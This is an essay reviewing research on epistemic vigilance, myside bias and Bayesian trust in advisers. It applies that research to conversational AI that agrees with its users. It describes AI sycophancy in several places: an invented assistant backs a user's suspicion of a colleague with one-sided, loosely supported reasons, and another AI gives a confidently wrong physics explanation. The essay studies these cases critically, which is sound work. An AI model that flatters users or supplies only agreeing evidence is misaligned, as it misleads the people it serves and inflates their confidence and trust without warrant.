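# Can well-argued AI agreement get past people's defences against misinformation?

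## What is epistemic vigilance, and what would count as evading it?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out the standard account in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey that draws on philosophy, linguistics and psychology and that they consider speculative in places. They had human speakers in mind. Many people now ask conversational AI systems about facts and about their own lives, and these systems often agree with them. Whether such agreement, when it comes with coherent reasons, gets past vigilance without having earned belief depends on what vigilance does and on what "gets past" means.

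### Why listeners need a guard

The argument for vigilance is that speakers and listeners want different things from communication. If competence were the only issue, a listener might do well to believe everybody, since other people make mistakes no more often than the listener does and know things the listener doesn't. But the listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false. These aims sometimes coincide, as when parents teach their children, but often they don't, and a listener with no defences could then lose more from communication than they gain. People nevertheless go on talking to one another, which Sperber and colleagues take as a sign that they calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average.

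Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because each loosely monitors where the others are going, mostly without noticing, and watches more closely when someone charges along absent-mindedly.

### Judging the source and testing the message

Vigilance towards the source means judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning enough to believe. A competent speaker has genuine information on the topic, and a benevolent one intends to share it with this particular audience. Both can vary with the occasion. Someone may trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. Working this out case by case takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants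 judged the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated at .73 with judgements made without a time limit. This correlation doesn't show that the quick judgements are accurate, and people are in fact poor at spotting liars from their behaviour.

The message itself gets a separate test, which the 2010 paper calls coherence checking. Listeners can't compare a new claim with everything they believe, but they have to bring some background beliefs to mind to understand it. Checking the claim against those beliefs takes little extra effort and can serve as an imperfect test of whether it is true. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Understanding her calls up what you know about the length of medical training, which suggests that 22 is too young for a doctor. You must now lower your confidence either in Lucy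 or in Gil's being a doctor. A listener rejects the claim if the speaker is plainly unreliable, but corrects the old belief if it was only a guess and the speaker is an authority. If the listener is confident of both, resolving the conflict usually takes conscious thought.

Coherence checking therefore tests a claim only against the beliefs that are active in the listener's mind at the time, and it reacts when the two conflict. A message that agrees with what the listener has just said will rarely conflict with those beliefs, whether or not it is true.

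A speaker can use this check to persuade a wary listener by giving an argument. In another of the paper's examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and Barbara answers that Steve has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. If she had simply told Andy that Steve has a girlfriend, he would have disagreed. Instead she gives him a premise that he already knows or will accept on her word, and leaves him to see that it fits poorly with his doubt. If the argument is good, the premises can persuade Andy without his trusting Barbara's judgement about Steve at all, though he may still be trusting her about the visits.

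On this view, people reason chiefly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. Myside bias is the tendency to find, produce and accept reasons for one's own side more readily than reasons against it. Sperber and colleagues call it confirmation bias and expect it in a faculty built for persuading. They consider it useful when people who disagree check each other's arguments, and hazardous when nobody does.

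### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding a speaker requires only tentative trust. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner, Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. If he chose the interpretation he could most easily agree with, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, as most people do, which would be true but not worth saying. To understand her, he has to work out what would be worth telling him if he accepted it, which is that Joan can easily afford champagne. He interprets the reply as if he were going to believe it, but he can still reject it. Vigilance starts along with comprehension, and listeners accept what they are told only if they find no reason to doubt it.

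The psychologist Daniel Gilbert holds that people believe an idea before they assess it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced this view to Spinoza, who thought that people accept every idea in the act of understanding it and may then "unaccept" it. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people first entertain an idea and only afterwards accept or reject it. The paper compares the mind to a library. Descartes' librarian puts a blue tag on nonfiction and a red tag on fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves labour but means that a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone tags it.

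The two libraries give the same answers if the librarian has time to finish, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people while they were processing statements. They told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words and showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The supposed Hopi nouns were all nonsense words. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which statements had been true and which false.

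| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that students identified correctly | 55% | 58% |
| False statements that students identified correctly | 55% | 35% |
| False statements that students remembered as true | 21% | 33% |
| True statements that students remembered as false | 22% | 17% |

Interruption made students worse at remembering which statements were false but did not affect their memory for true ones, as Spinoza's library would predict. The experiment was small, and each student saw only two false statements with an interruption. The rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067), although the pattern in the correct answers met it.

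Sperber and colleagues raised a different objection, that the students had no reason to care whether the statements were true. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor has no further implications, and a listener who keeps vigilance to a minimum for useless information will, if forced to guess, guess that an assertion is true. In support, they cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), who kept Gilbert's general design but used statements that would be informative if false. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, for example, suggests a good deal about Patrick. With such statements, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

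Later work has mostly weakened Gilbert's view further. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world and varied how plausible they were. Participants mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but did the opposite when they were implausible. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, pointed out that the older studies did not separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them true or false, and used a statistical model to estimate memory and guessing separately. Where most of the claims carried a "true" badge, the estimated chance of remembering the badge was .62 for true claims and .66 for false ones; where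 most carried a "false" badge, it was .61 and .57. Neither difference was significant, but if people mentally tagged only falsehoods, they should have remembered the "false" badges better. Nadarevic and Bell did not interrupt participants, so they tested the tagging idea but not the effect of distraction.

Some evidence points the other way. In three experiments, Mikell and Powell (2025, *Illusory implications*) showed 1,020 participants statements in settings that gave no reason to believe them. One statement was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Seeing such premises changed how true participants later found other statements that the premises implied or ruled out, such as the (true) statement that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity alone can't easily explain this, because the second statement was new to the participants.

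On balance, these results count against belief as an automatic first step, but they leave room for a milder bias towards acceptance, which Sperber and colleagues themselves allow for. On either account, listeners end up believing a claim they have no reason to doubt, so we can ask about agreeable AI without settling the dispute.

### Sycophancy, and two ways of agreeing

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm its user whether or not that is warranted. In people, the word implies a motive, usually some advantage the flatterer hopes to gain. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, attribute sycophancy in AI to training data, design choices and the goals developers train towards. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes replacing the word with "complacency" to avoid implying a motive. The older term remains in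 use, and it is harmless as long as readers don't infer a motive from it.

The definition covers quite different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured sycophancy as agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in a personal quarrel, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they framed a request for advice. Results from one kind of study may not carry over to another.

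A sycophantic answer doesn't have to be false either. Du and colleagues use this point to separate sycophancy from hallucination, the production of made-up content. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes hallucination as introducing falsehoods and sycophancy as biasing which data people see. Selective evidence, meaning true items chosen because they support the user's view, can leave the user badly misinformed.

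It therefore helps to separate affirmation from argued agreement. Affirmation is praise, warmth and endorsement that add no evidence ("You're right to be upset"). Argued agreement comes with reasons or evidence. The two seem to affect people differently. In experiments with sycophantic chatbots, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* traced the rise in users' certainty to one-sided facts, and their enjoyment to validation. Affirmation alone gives listeners very little to check for coherence. Argued agreement gives them premises, as Barbara gave Andy, though she was arguing against what he had just said.

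An invented case will help to keep these things apart. A user suspects a colleague of taking credit for their work. The user tells an AI assistant that the colleague presented a joint project to their manager while the user was away, that the slides carried only the colleague's name, and that the manager was full of praise. Is the suspicion fair? The assistant agrees that it is, and gives four reasons:

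1. The colleague could have waited until the user was back.
2. Leaving a co-author's name off the slides is seldom an accident.
3. The colleague apparently accepted the praise without sharing it.
4. People who take credit tend to do so when the other person is out of the room.

All four are plausible. The first and third build on the user's own account, though the third also supplies the colleague's response, which the user never described. The other two are generalisations that the user must take on trust or test against experience. Nothing in the list would help distinguish a thief from a colleague whom the manager had asked for a few slides at an hour's notice.

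People take personal conflicts to AI systems. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model, and found that sycophantic models left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a chatbot is on average 49 percent more likely than a human adviser to affirm the asker's point of view.

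Source monitoring, which means working out whether a remembered idea came from one's own thought, another person or a machine, can also become harder with time. A month later, the user may remember all four reasons but not which ones came from the assistant. If so, any doubts about the assistant will not lead the user to question those reasons.

### Three meanings of "evade"

If the assistant's answer leaves the user surer about the colleague, it has not necessarily evaded anything. Argument is the usual way to persuade a wary listener, and a listener who changes their mind after weighing good reasons has been vigilant. A false belief does not prove that vigilance failed, either. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, proposes judging people by how they use the evidence they have. By that standard, a reader has done well to accept a false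 claim if nothing they know counts against it, but has done badly to accept a true one because it sounded confident. "Evasion" should mean that someone accepted a belief without the scrutiny it called for, which can happen in three ways.

A message may evade vigilance because deliberate scrutiny never starts. The reader doesn't look for other explanations, say, or ask someone who was in the room. In the 2010 theory, any utterance that sets off comprehension also sets off vigilance. Kubsch likewise holds that people can't switch off the quick check, and cites experiments in which readers slowed down at claims that contradicted their knowledge even when told to ignore the contradiction. But in Kubsch's model, people make the effort of deliberate scrutiny only once their doubt has crossed a threshold. Maynard (2026) makes a similar suggestion in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, that people accept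 by default what a source tells them if it shows none of the usual triggers for doubt. The user with the suspect colleague would read the four reasons, find nothing odd in them, and start drafting a complaint.

The check may also run on cues that carry no information. Here the user does ask whether the assistant is competent and well-meaning. It writes clearly, it has no stake in the office quarrel, and it came down on the user's side after hearing the facts. In a human adviser each of these would count for something. A confident person risks their reputation by being wrong, as Kubsch notes, and a language model can produce the same confident prose with no such risk. The agreement itself may be just as empty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is right, once the assistant has agreed, are

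odds after = odds before × P(agrees | user is right) / P(agrees | user is wrong)

If the assistant would agree nine times in ten whether the user is right or wrong, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the user learns nothing from its verdict. If it would agree nine times in ten with users who are right and three times in ten with users who are wrong, its agreement raises even odds that the user is right to three to one. Agreement is informative when it is more likely if the user is right than if the user is wrong, but a single conversation looks the same in both cases. The assistant's reasons need separate assessment, because an assistant that always agrees can still mention a relevant fact. Coherence checking helps little here, because the assistant built most of its case from what the user told it.

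Finally, the check may raise a doubt that leaves the belief unchanged. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI replies that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises and so dissipates some of its energy. This is wrong, because the ball gets that energy back on the way down. A student who knows some physics may sense a problem but accept the answer because it sounds technical. Kubsch, whose paper is theoretical, notes that no one has yet tested this disposition to act on one's doubts in the cases that matter most, where the AI is confidently wrong. In the office example, the user would think "it always takes my side" and send the complaint anyway. This counts as evasion if the user did nothing about the doubt, but not if they asked a colleague who was at the meeting and confirmed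 their original suspicion.

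## Why do arguments for what we already believe get less scrutiny?

The user who suspected a colleague of taking credit readily accepted the assistant's four reasons. If the assistant had defended the colleague with equally loose generalisations, such as that people often present for co-workers who are away, the user would probably have asked how it could know. Psychologists have studied this difference for decades by having people judge arguments written by other people. They have shown fairly clearly that it exists, but they disagree more about its causes and whether it is a fault at all.

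### Conflict starts the check

According to Sperber and colleagues, new information can matter to a listener by combining with existing beliefs to yield a new conclusion, by making the listener more or less confident of something, or by contradicting what the listener thinks. Only a contradiction or a poor fit triggers a separate process of deciding what to believe. A message that supports a belief can therefore raise the listener's confidence without triggering that process.

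Research on reading suggests that people notice, without trying, when a sentence fits poorly with what they know. In 2013 Maj-Britt Isberner and Tobias Richter had people read sentences while doing a task in which the meaning was irrelevant, such as judging whether a word was spelled correctly. Readers were slower to answer "yes" when the word made the sentence implausible. But they were reacting to whether what the sentence described was plausible, and a bad argument can consist entirely of plausible sentences. For example, it is plausible that people seldom leave a co-author's name off by accident, and nothing in that sentence prompts the user to ask whether it tells them anything about the colleague.

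### Same evidence, different grades

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on the subject in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students first saw a brief summary of the results, then the details of the method along with criticisms. They rated how well done and how convincing each study was, on scales from −8 to 8.

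Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online, keeping the format and the wording of the questions. These are the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

| | Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
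| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both years, both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing. We can't tell from the ratings whether people were too kind to one study or too harsh on the other. The opponents in 1979 gave even the study on their own side an average rating of only 0.1, so they don't seem to have accepted it uncritically.

Three more recent experiments had similar results. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people to judge everyday arguments about disputed political claims, such as whether abortion should be legal in the United States. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that, across the three experiments, participants' prior beliefs affected their judgements more than the quality of the arguments did.

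### What people do with an unwelcome argument

Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that reading any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. In their account, if the argument fits those beliefs, the reader judges it immediately. If it doesn't, the reader deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, and anything they find counts against the argument.

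A simpler explanation is that people know more arguments for their own side. If so, an opponent and a supporter of the death penalty would each recall about as much when reading a given argument, but what they recalled would favour different sides. By contrast, Edwards and Smith's account implies that people should take longer over an argument they disagree with and have more thoughts about it.

In their first experiment, 54 University of Michigan students rated 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, for example that we should abolish the death penalty because it risks killing innocent people. The researchers told students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it. They had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier.

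On five of the seven issues, students rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with, and spent significantly longer reading them. The two exceptions were random checks of drivers' blood alcohol and the death penalty for murderers under 16. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these. Afterwards, students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. They tended to write more when they disagreed, although the difference was statistically significant on only three issues, and much of the extra writing was objections.

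The second experiment used one argument against the death penalty and 85 students at Brown University, chosen so that supporters and opponents had similar knowledge of the subject. Students who disagreed with the argument listed 5.21 thoughts on average, compared with 3.45 for those who agreed. Students with strong feelings produced more objections than the others when they disagreed, but no more supporting points when they agreed. Strong feelings therefore seem to have led students to attack an argument they disagreed with, but not to think more about one they agreed with.

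Some of the extra objections repeated earlier ones. A student in the first experiment, arguing that gay and lesbian couples should be able to adopt, wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. The students were told to give distinct points, but those with strong feelings seem to have kept objecting after they ran out of new ones.

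Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought such one-line arguments were too tame, so they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from political groups' publications. They ran two studies with 262 students at Stony Brook University, who rated four arguments on each side of an issue. The researchers asked participants to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Even so, participants generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger. In the second study, participants also listed their thoughts about the arguments. They wrote far more about the opposing ones, and nearly all of it was critical.

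On average, participants spent only one or two seconds longer reading opposing arguments, a difference that fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .068). The difference was larger, at 25 to 50 percent, among participants who knew more about politics or felt strongly about the issue. Those with little knowledge and weak opinions actually spent longer on arguments they agreed with. Unequal scrutiny is therefore a tendency of people with strong views and the knowledge to defend them, so we shouldn't expect it in every conversation.

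Taber and Lodge also let participants choose what to read. Participants could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it. Those who were politically knowledgeable chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. An assistant that always agrees with its user supplies only arguments for the user's side, so the user doesn't have to select them.

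### Rejecting one's own arguments

In all these studies, people might have had good reasons to reach different verdicts, since they knew different things or were judging different arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge an argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

The researchers gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answers. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's.

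Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed a switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They did so more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than the right one (41%), so they weren't just being contrary.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then had to write an argument for it, but could change their answer. Writing the argument barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. They abandoned 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who later missed the switch rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. This group solved the switched problem 43% of the time before seeing their argument as another person's and 64% of the time afterwards.

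The results exclude everyone who noticed the switch. People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice, so the remaining participants were disproportionately those who had got it wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the research, raised the possibility that some of them were paying little attention. Inattention could explain why they failed to recognise their own words, but it wouldn't readily explain why they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. Still, the exact percentages may not hold for more attentive people.

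Participants believed both that someone else had written the argument and that it contradicted their own answer. Either belief could have made them more careful, and the design can't separate their effects. The difference matters for AI because an assistant that agrees with its user gives reasons the user didn't write for a conclusion the user already holds. If people are careful because someone else wrote the argument, the user will examine the assistant's reasons properly, but if they are careful because they disagree with it, the user will treat those reasons about as leniently as their own.

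Trouche and colleagues think that people scrutinise an argument more when they disagree with its conclusion. They cite earlier work on logical arguments in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and were poor at telling valid ones from invalid ones, even though they had written none of them. Edwards and Smith's students had not written the arguments they scrutinised less, either.

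Trust in the source of an argument may affect how people evaluate it less than one would expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either strongly trusted or strongly distrusted, and people's evaluations of the arguments did not seem to differ. Mercier and Sperber call the results preliminary. They allow that trust may affect how much effort someone puts into understanding an argument, but they expect the same effort to lead to the same verdict, just as a mathematical proof is equally convincing whoever presents it. If they are right, telling users to distrust an assistant won't by itself make its arguments seem weaker to them.

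### Reasoning with and without an opponent

People are easily satisfied with their own arguments, even though they can spot the flaws a few minutes later. The usual explanation, that people avoid thinking because it is hard work, doesn't account for the same people becoming more careful, for the same small payment, once they thought the argument was someone else's and disagreed with it.

One explanation is Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, which holds that people reason chiefly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. Reasoning works poorly for correcting one's own intuitions and making better decisions, which most psychologists have taken to be its purpose. People fail simple logical problems and tend to find reasons for whatever they already thought.

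If reasoning serves persuasion, both myside bias and weak opening arguments make sense. Trouche and colleagues point out that working out in advance what would persuade a particular listener takes effort. It is often easier to say the first thing that comes to mind and wait for an objection, which shows what needs fixing. The listener has to be more careful, because accepting a bad argument can leave them with a false belief.

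When two people disagree, they divide the work of reasoning. Each looks for reasons on one side, which is easier than looking on both, and each has a motive to find flaws the other has overlooked. Neither needs to be impartial for the better argument to win. When nobody disagrees, people still produce one-sided arguments, but nobody examines them and corrects their flaws.

The evolutionary part of this theory is hard to test, but we can doubt it and still accept the pattern it is meant to explain. From that pattern alone, we can predict what happens when a partner always agrees. The user starts with a rough argument, as people do, and has no reason to improve it because the partner doesn't object. The partner then adds more reasons, which the user checks only lightly because they support the user's conclusion. Neither the original argument nor the added reasons have been properly examined,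 although the user may feel that they have talked the matter through.

If this explanation is right, an AI that argues for what users already believe should make them more confident but not more accurate. Weak arguments should raise confidence nearly as much as strong ones, at least among users who have a view to defend. This should mainly harm users who were already wrong, because those who were right would have reached the same conclusion anyway, though with less confidence. An AI that raised even one serious objection should do better, since the user would have something to answer.

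People who think alone face much the same danger, but they eventually run short of new reasons, like Edwards and Smith's students, who repeated themselves. A language model can keep supplying new ones for as long as the user wants them. None of these experiments tested such an exchange. Participants read fixed arguments, and nobody replied to what they wrote.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

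Giving less scrutiny to an argument for what we already believe isn't obviously a mistake. Edwards and Smith themselves defend it on the grounds that looking for a flaw takes effort, and the effort is worthwhile only if there is a good chance of finding one.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that catching a flaw is worth 10 points to you, that looking for it costs 3, and that you will find it if it is there. You should look whenever

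P(flaw) × 10 > 3

that is, whenever the chance of a flaw is above 30%. Now suppose that someone offers you an argument meant to prove a claim that you think has a 10% chance of being true. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the claim must be true. So before you have examined the argument, you can't give it more than a 10% chance of being sound. It has at least a 90% chance of containing a flaw, and you should look. If you think the claim is 90% likely, the same reasoning puts the chance of a flaw at no less than 10%, which may be too low to bother.

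Scientists often check expected results less carefully than unexpected ones. Edwards and Smith describe a psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect. The psychologist will spend a long time looking for what went wrong, but would probably have accepted the result if the experiment had shown the effect. This is sensible on any one occasion, but it makes mistakes that happen to produce the expected result more likely to go unnoticed.

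Edwards and Smith note that the defence works only if the person formed the original belief reasonably, and they doubt that people always do so on subjects like abortion. They also see no justification for counting the same objection twice.

The calculation gives only a minimum for the chance that an argument is flawed. A claim that is 90% likely to be true may still have a dreadful argument behind it, so skipping the search for flaws makes sense only if people who argue for true claims usually argue well. That may be a fair assumption about a knowledgeable friend, but it is much less safe with an assistant that would have found reasons for whatever the user believed. The user's confidence in the conclusion is then a poor guide to the quality of the assistant's reasons, which depends on how it produces them.

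Even when it is reasonable to accept an argument without checking it, doing so gives little reason to become more confident in its conclusion. Someone who accepts an argument because its conclusion already seemed likely would have accepted a bad one just as readily. Their confidence should therefore stay roughly where it was, unless the argument includes a new fact that they have separate reason to trust. Otherwise they are counting their original belief twice, first as a reason not to check the argument and then, in the form of the unchecked argument, as further support.

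Taber and Lodge have some sympathy for people who give their own considered opinions more weight than new information, especially in politics, where opponents choose what to publicise. But they also hold that people can't learn from evidence if they judge its quality by their prior opinions. Sources on people's own side also choose what to publicise, and people have less reason to notice when they do.

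### Both sides move the same way

Another objection is that all this concerns how people rate arguments, when what matters is what they end up believing. Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed an effect on belief too. After reading the same two studies, supporters of the death penalty reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against. If mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart, they must be very biased in how they treat unwelcome arguments.

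This part of the study has held up much less well than the ratings. The researchers asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found a large bias in how people assessed material on two controversial issues, and people again reported moving apart on the death penalty. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views directly has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

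Guess and Coppock's main criticism of the original experiment is that it had no control group, because everyone saw the same evidence. They ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned what people saw. One used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and presented an invented study linking strict gun laws to either less or more gun crime. They found no sign that evidence against people's views strengthened those views, though they had thought this especially likely so soon after the shooting.

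In another of the experiments, 1,169 people watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage, then rated their support for a raise from 1 to 7. The published article printed the wrong table for this question, so the figures below come from a later list of corrections, *Errata*. They show the estimated change in support, allowing for differences between participants.

| View beforehand | Effect of videos for a raise | Effect of videos against a raise |
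|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +0.77 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| In between | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| In favour | +0.35 | −0.48 |

Every group moved in the direction of the videos it saw, and people moved further when the videos contradicted them than when the videos agreed with them. This counts against the idea that people readily accept arguments for their own side and resist arguments against it. Part of the explanation may be that those in favour already averaged more than 6 out of 7, which left them little room to move up. People may also have heard the arguments for their own side before. And the scale measured how much participants supported a raise, so someone who became surer of the same position might not have changed their score.

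In the third experiment, on the death penalty, the two sides didn't respond equally. Each study finding no deterrent effect lowered support among the death penalty's supporters by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Neither kind of study changed opponents' support by an amount distinguishable from zero. Neither side moved against the evidence on average, though Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a few people who did.

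In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book that draws on 23 survey experiments, Coppock (2021) argues that, as a general rule, people on opposite sides of an issue who receive the same persuasive information both move towards it by a small and roughly equal amount. Coppock concedes that the rule can't hold for everyone and every kind of message. It still seriously challenges more pessimistic claims about human reasoning, including Taber and Lodge's finding that participants with the most biased ratings became more extreme after reading a balanced set of arguments. Coppock holds that the evidence for such backlash comes from weak research designs.

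Guess and Coppock's experiments are less of a challenge to the claim that people scrutinise arguments they agree with less closely. A person can call a study poor and still shift a little towards its conclusion, and Guess and Coppock's own replication reproduced the biased ratings almost exactly. The experiments also tested whether people move in the direction of the evidence, not whether a bad argument moves them less than a good one.

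Parallel updating even gives a reason to worry about an agreeable assistant. In the survey experiments, researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one side of the case, whereas an assistant that always agrees would choose the side the user already believed. If people on both sides move a little towards whatever they are shown, supporters who hear only supporting arguments and opponents who hear only opposing ones will drift apart, even if neither group reasons worse than the other. The minimum-wage results suggest that the drift from any one message would be small, but we can't infer from experiments with one or two messages how far it would go over months of conversation.

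## Why does agreement from an AI raise trust in it?

When someone agrees with us, we learn about them as well as about the question. If you are fairly sure of an answer and a stranger gives the same one, the stranger probably knows the subject. People rely on this inference most when they can't check an adviser in any other way. It works well as long as the adviser would have disagreed with a wrong answer, but it also leads people to trust an assistant that agrees with nearly everybody.

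### What one agreement is worth

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this inference in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They assumed that a witness is either reliable or answers at random, so a report changes our opinion of both the witness and the claim. Ulrike Hahn and colleagues have since compared such models with how people judge sources.

Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and asks a source about it. The source is equally likely to be informed or guessing. An informed source is right 90% of the time, and a guessing source agrees with the user half the time, whatever the truth. An informed source will agree if the claim is true and it answers correctly, or if the claim is false and it makes a mistake:

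P(agrees | informed) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(agrees | guessing) = 0.5

If the source agrees, the chance that it is informed rises from 50% to about 60%:

P(informed | agrees) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60

The claim becomes more likely too. Averaged over the two kinds of source, a true claim meets with agreement 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so

P(true | agrees) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

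The user has rationally become more confident in both the claim and the source without checking anything. If the source had disagreed, the user's confidence should have fallen to 63% that the claim is true and 34% that the source is informed.

The extra trust in the source comes from the user's own confidence in the claim. A user who was only 50% sure would learn nothing about the source from its agreement, because they would expect an informed source to agree just as often as a guessing one. The surer people are, the more they should trust a source that agrees with them, and people who are sure but wrong will also trust it more.

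If the source would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its agreement is no evidence for the claim, and the user should stay 80% sure of it. A user who doesn't know the source would agree anyway will still move to 90%, and the mistake grows with repetition. Suppose the source agrees with five unrelated claims, each of which the user is 80% sure of. Each agreement multiplies the user's odds that the source is informed by 0.74/0.5, or 1.48. After five, those odds have risen from even to about seven to one, or 88%.

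The user's mistake is to consider only informed and guessing sources, and to leave out sources that agree with everything. If the user had given all three kinds equal weight, one agreement would barely change the one-in-three chance that the source is informed, and would raise the user's confidence in the claim only to 86%. After five agreements out of five, the user should be about 80% sure that the source agrees with everything, since an informed source would probably have objected at least once. A user who considered only the first two kinds would instead trust the source more after the same five agreements.

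### Advisers who agree too often

People seem to judge advisers by whether they agree with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. They said how sure they were, heard the recorded voice of one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

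In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' answers didn't depend on the participants' answers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Even without feedback, participants let the better advisers influence them more, although the difference in stated trust was not quite significant. Agreement gave participants a way to tell which advisers were better, because someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, but with one who is right 60% of the time on only 54%.

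The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by making the advisers' answers depend on whether the participant was right. The last column of the table shows how often each adviser agreed with right answers, divided by how often it agreed with wrong ones. When this ratio is above 1, an adviser's agreement is evidence that the participant is right.

| Adviser | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Ratio |
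|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agreed often | 93% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% accurate, agreed less | 79% | 17% | 4.7 |
| 60% accurate, agreed often | 79% | 83% | 0.9 |
| 60% accurate, agreed less | 64% | 50% | 1.3 |

Agreement from the third adviser was weak evidence that the participant had made a mistake. Yet among people who got no feedback, trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed, and accuracy made no detectable difference. Among those who got feedback, accuracy had more influence than agreement, but people still preferred whichever of two equally accurate advisers agreed with them more. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people may give more weight to an answer that confirms their own than to one that contradicts it, which would be a form of myside bias.

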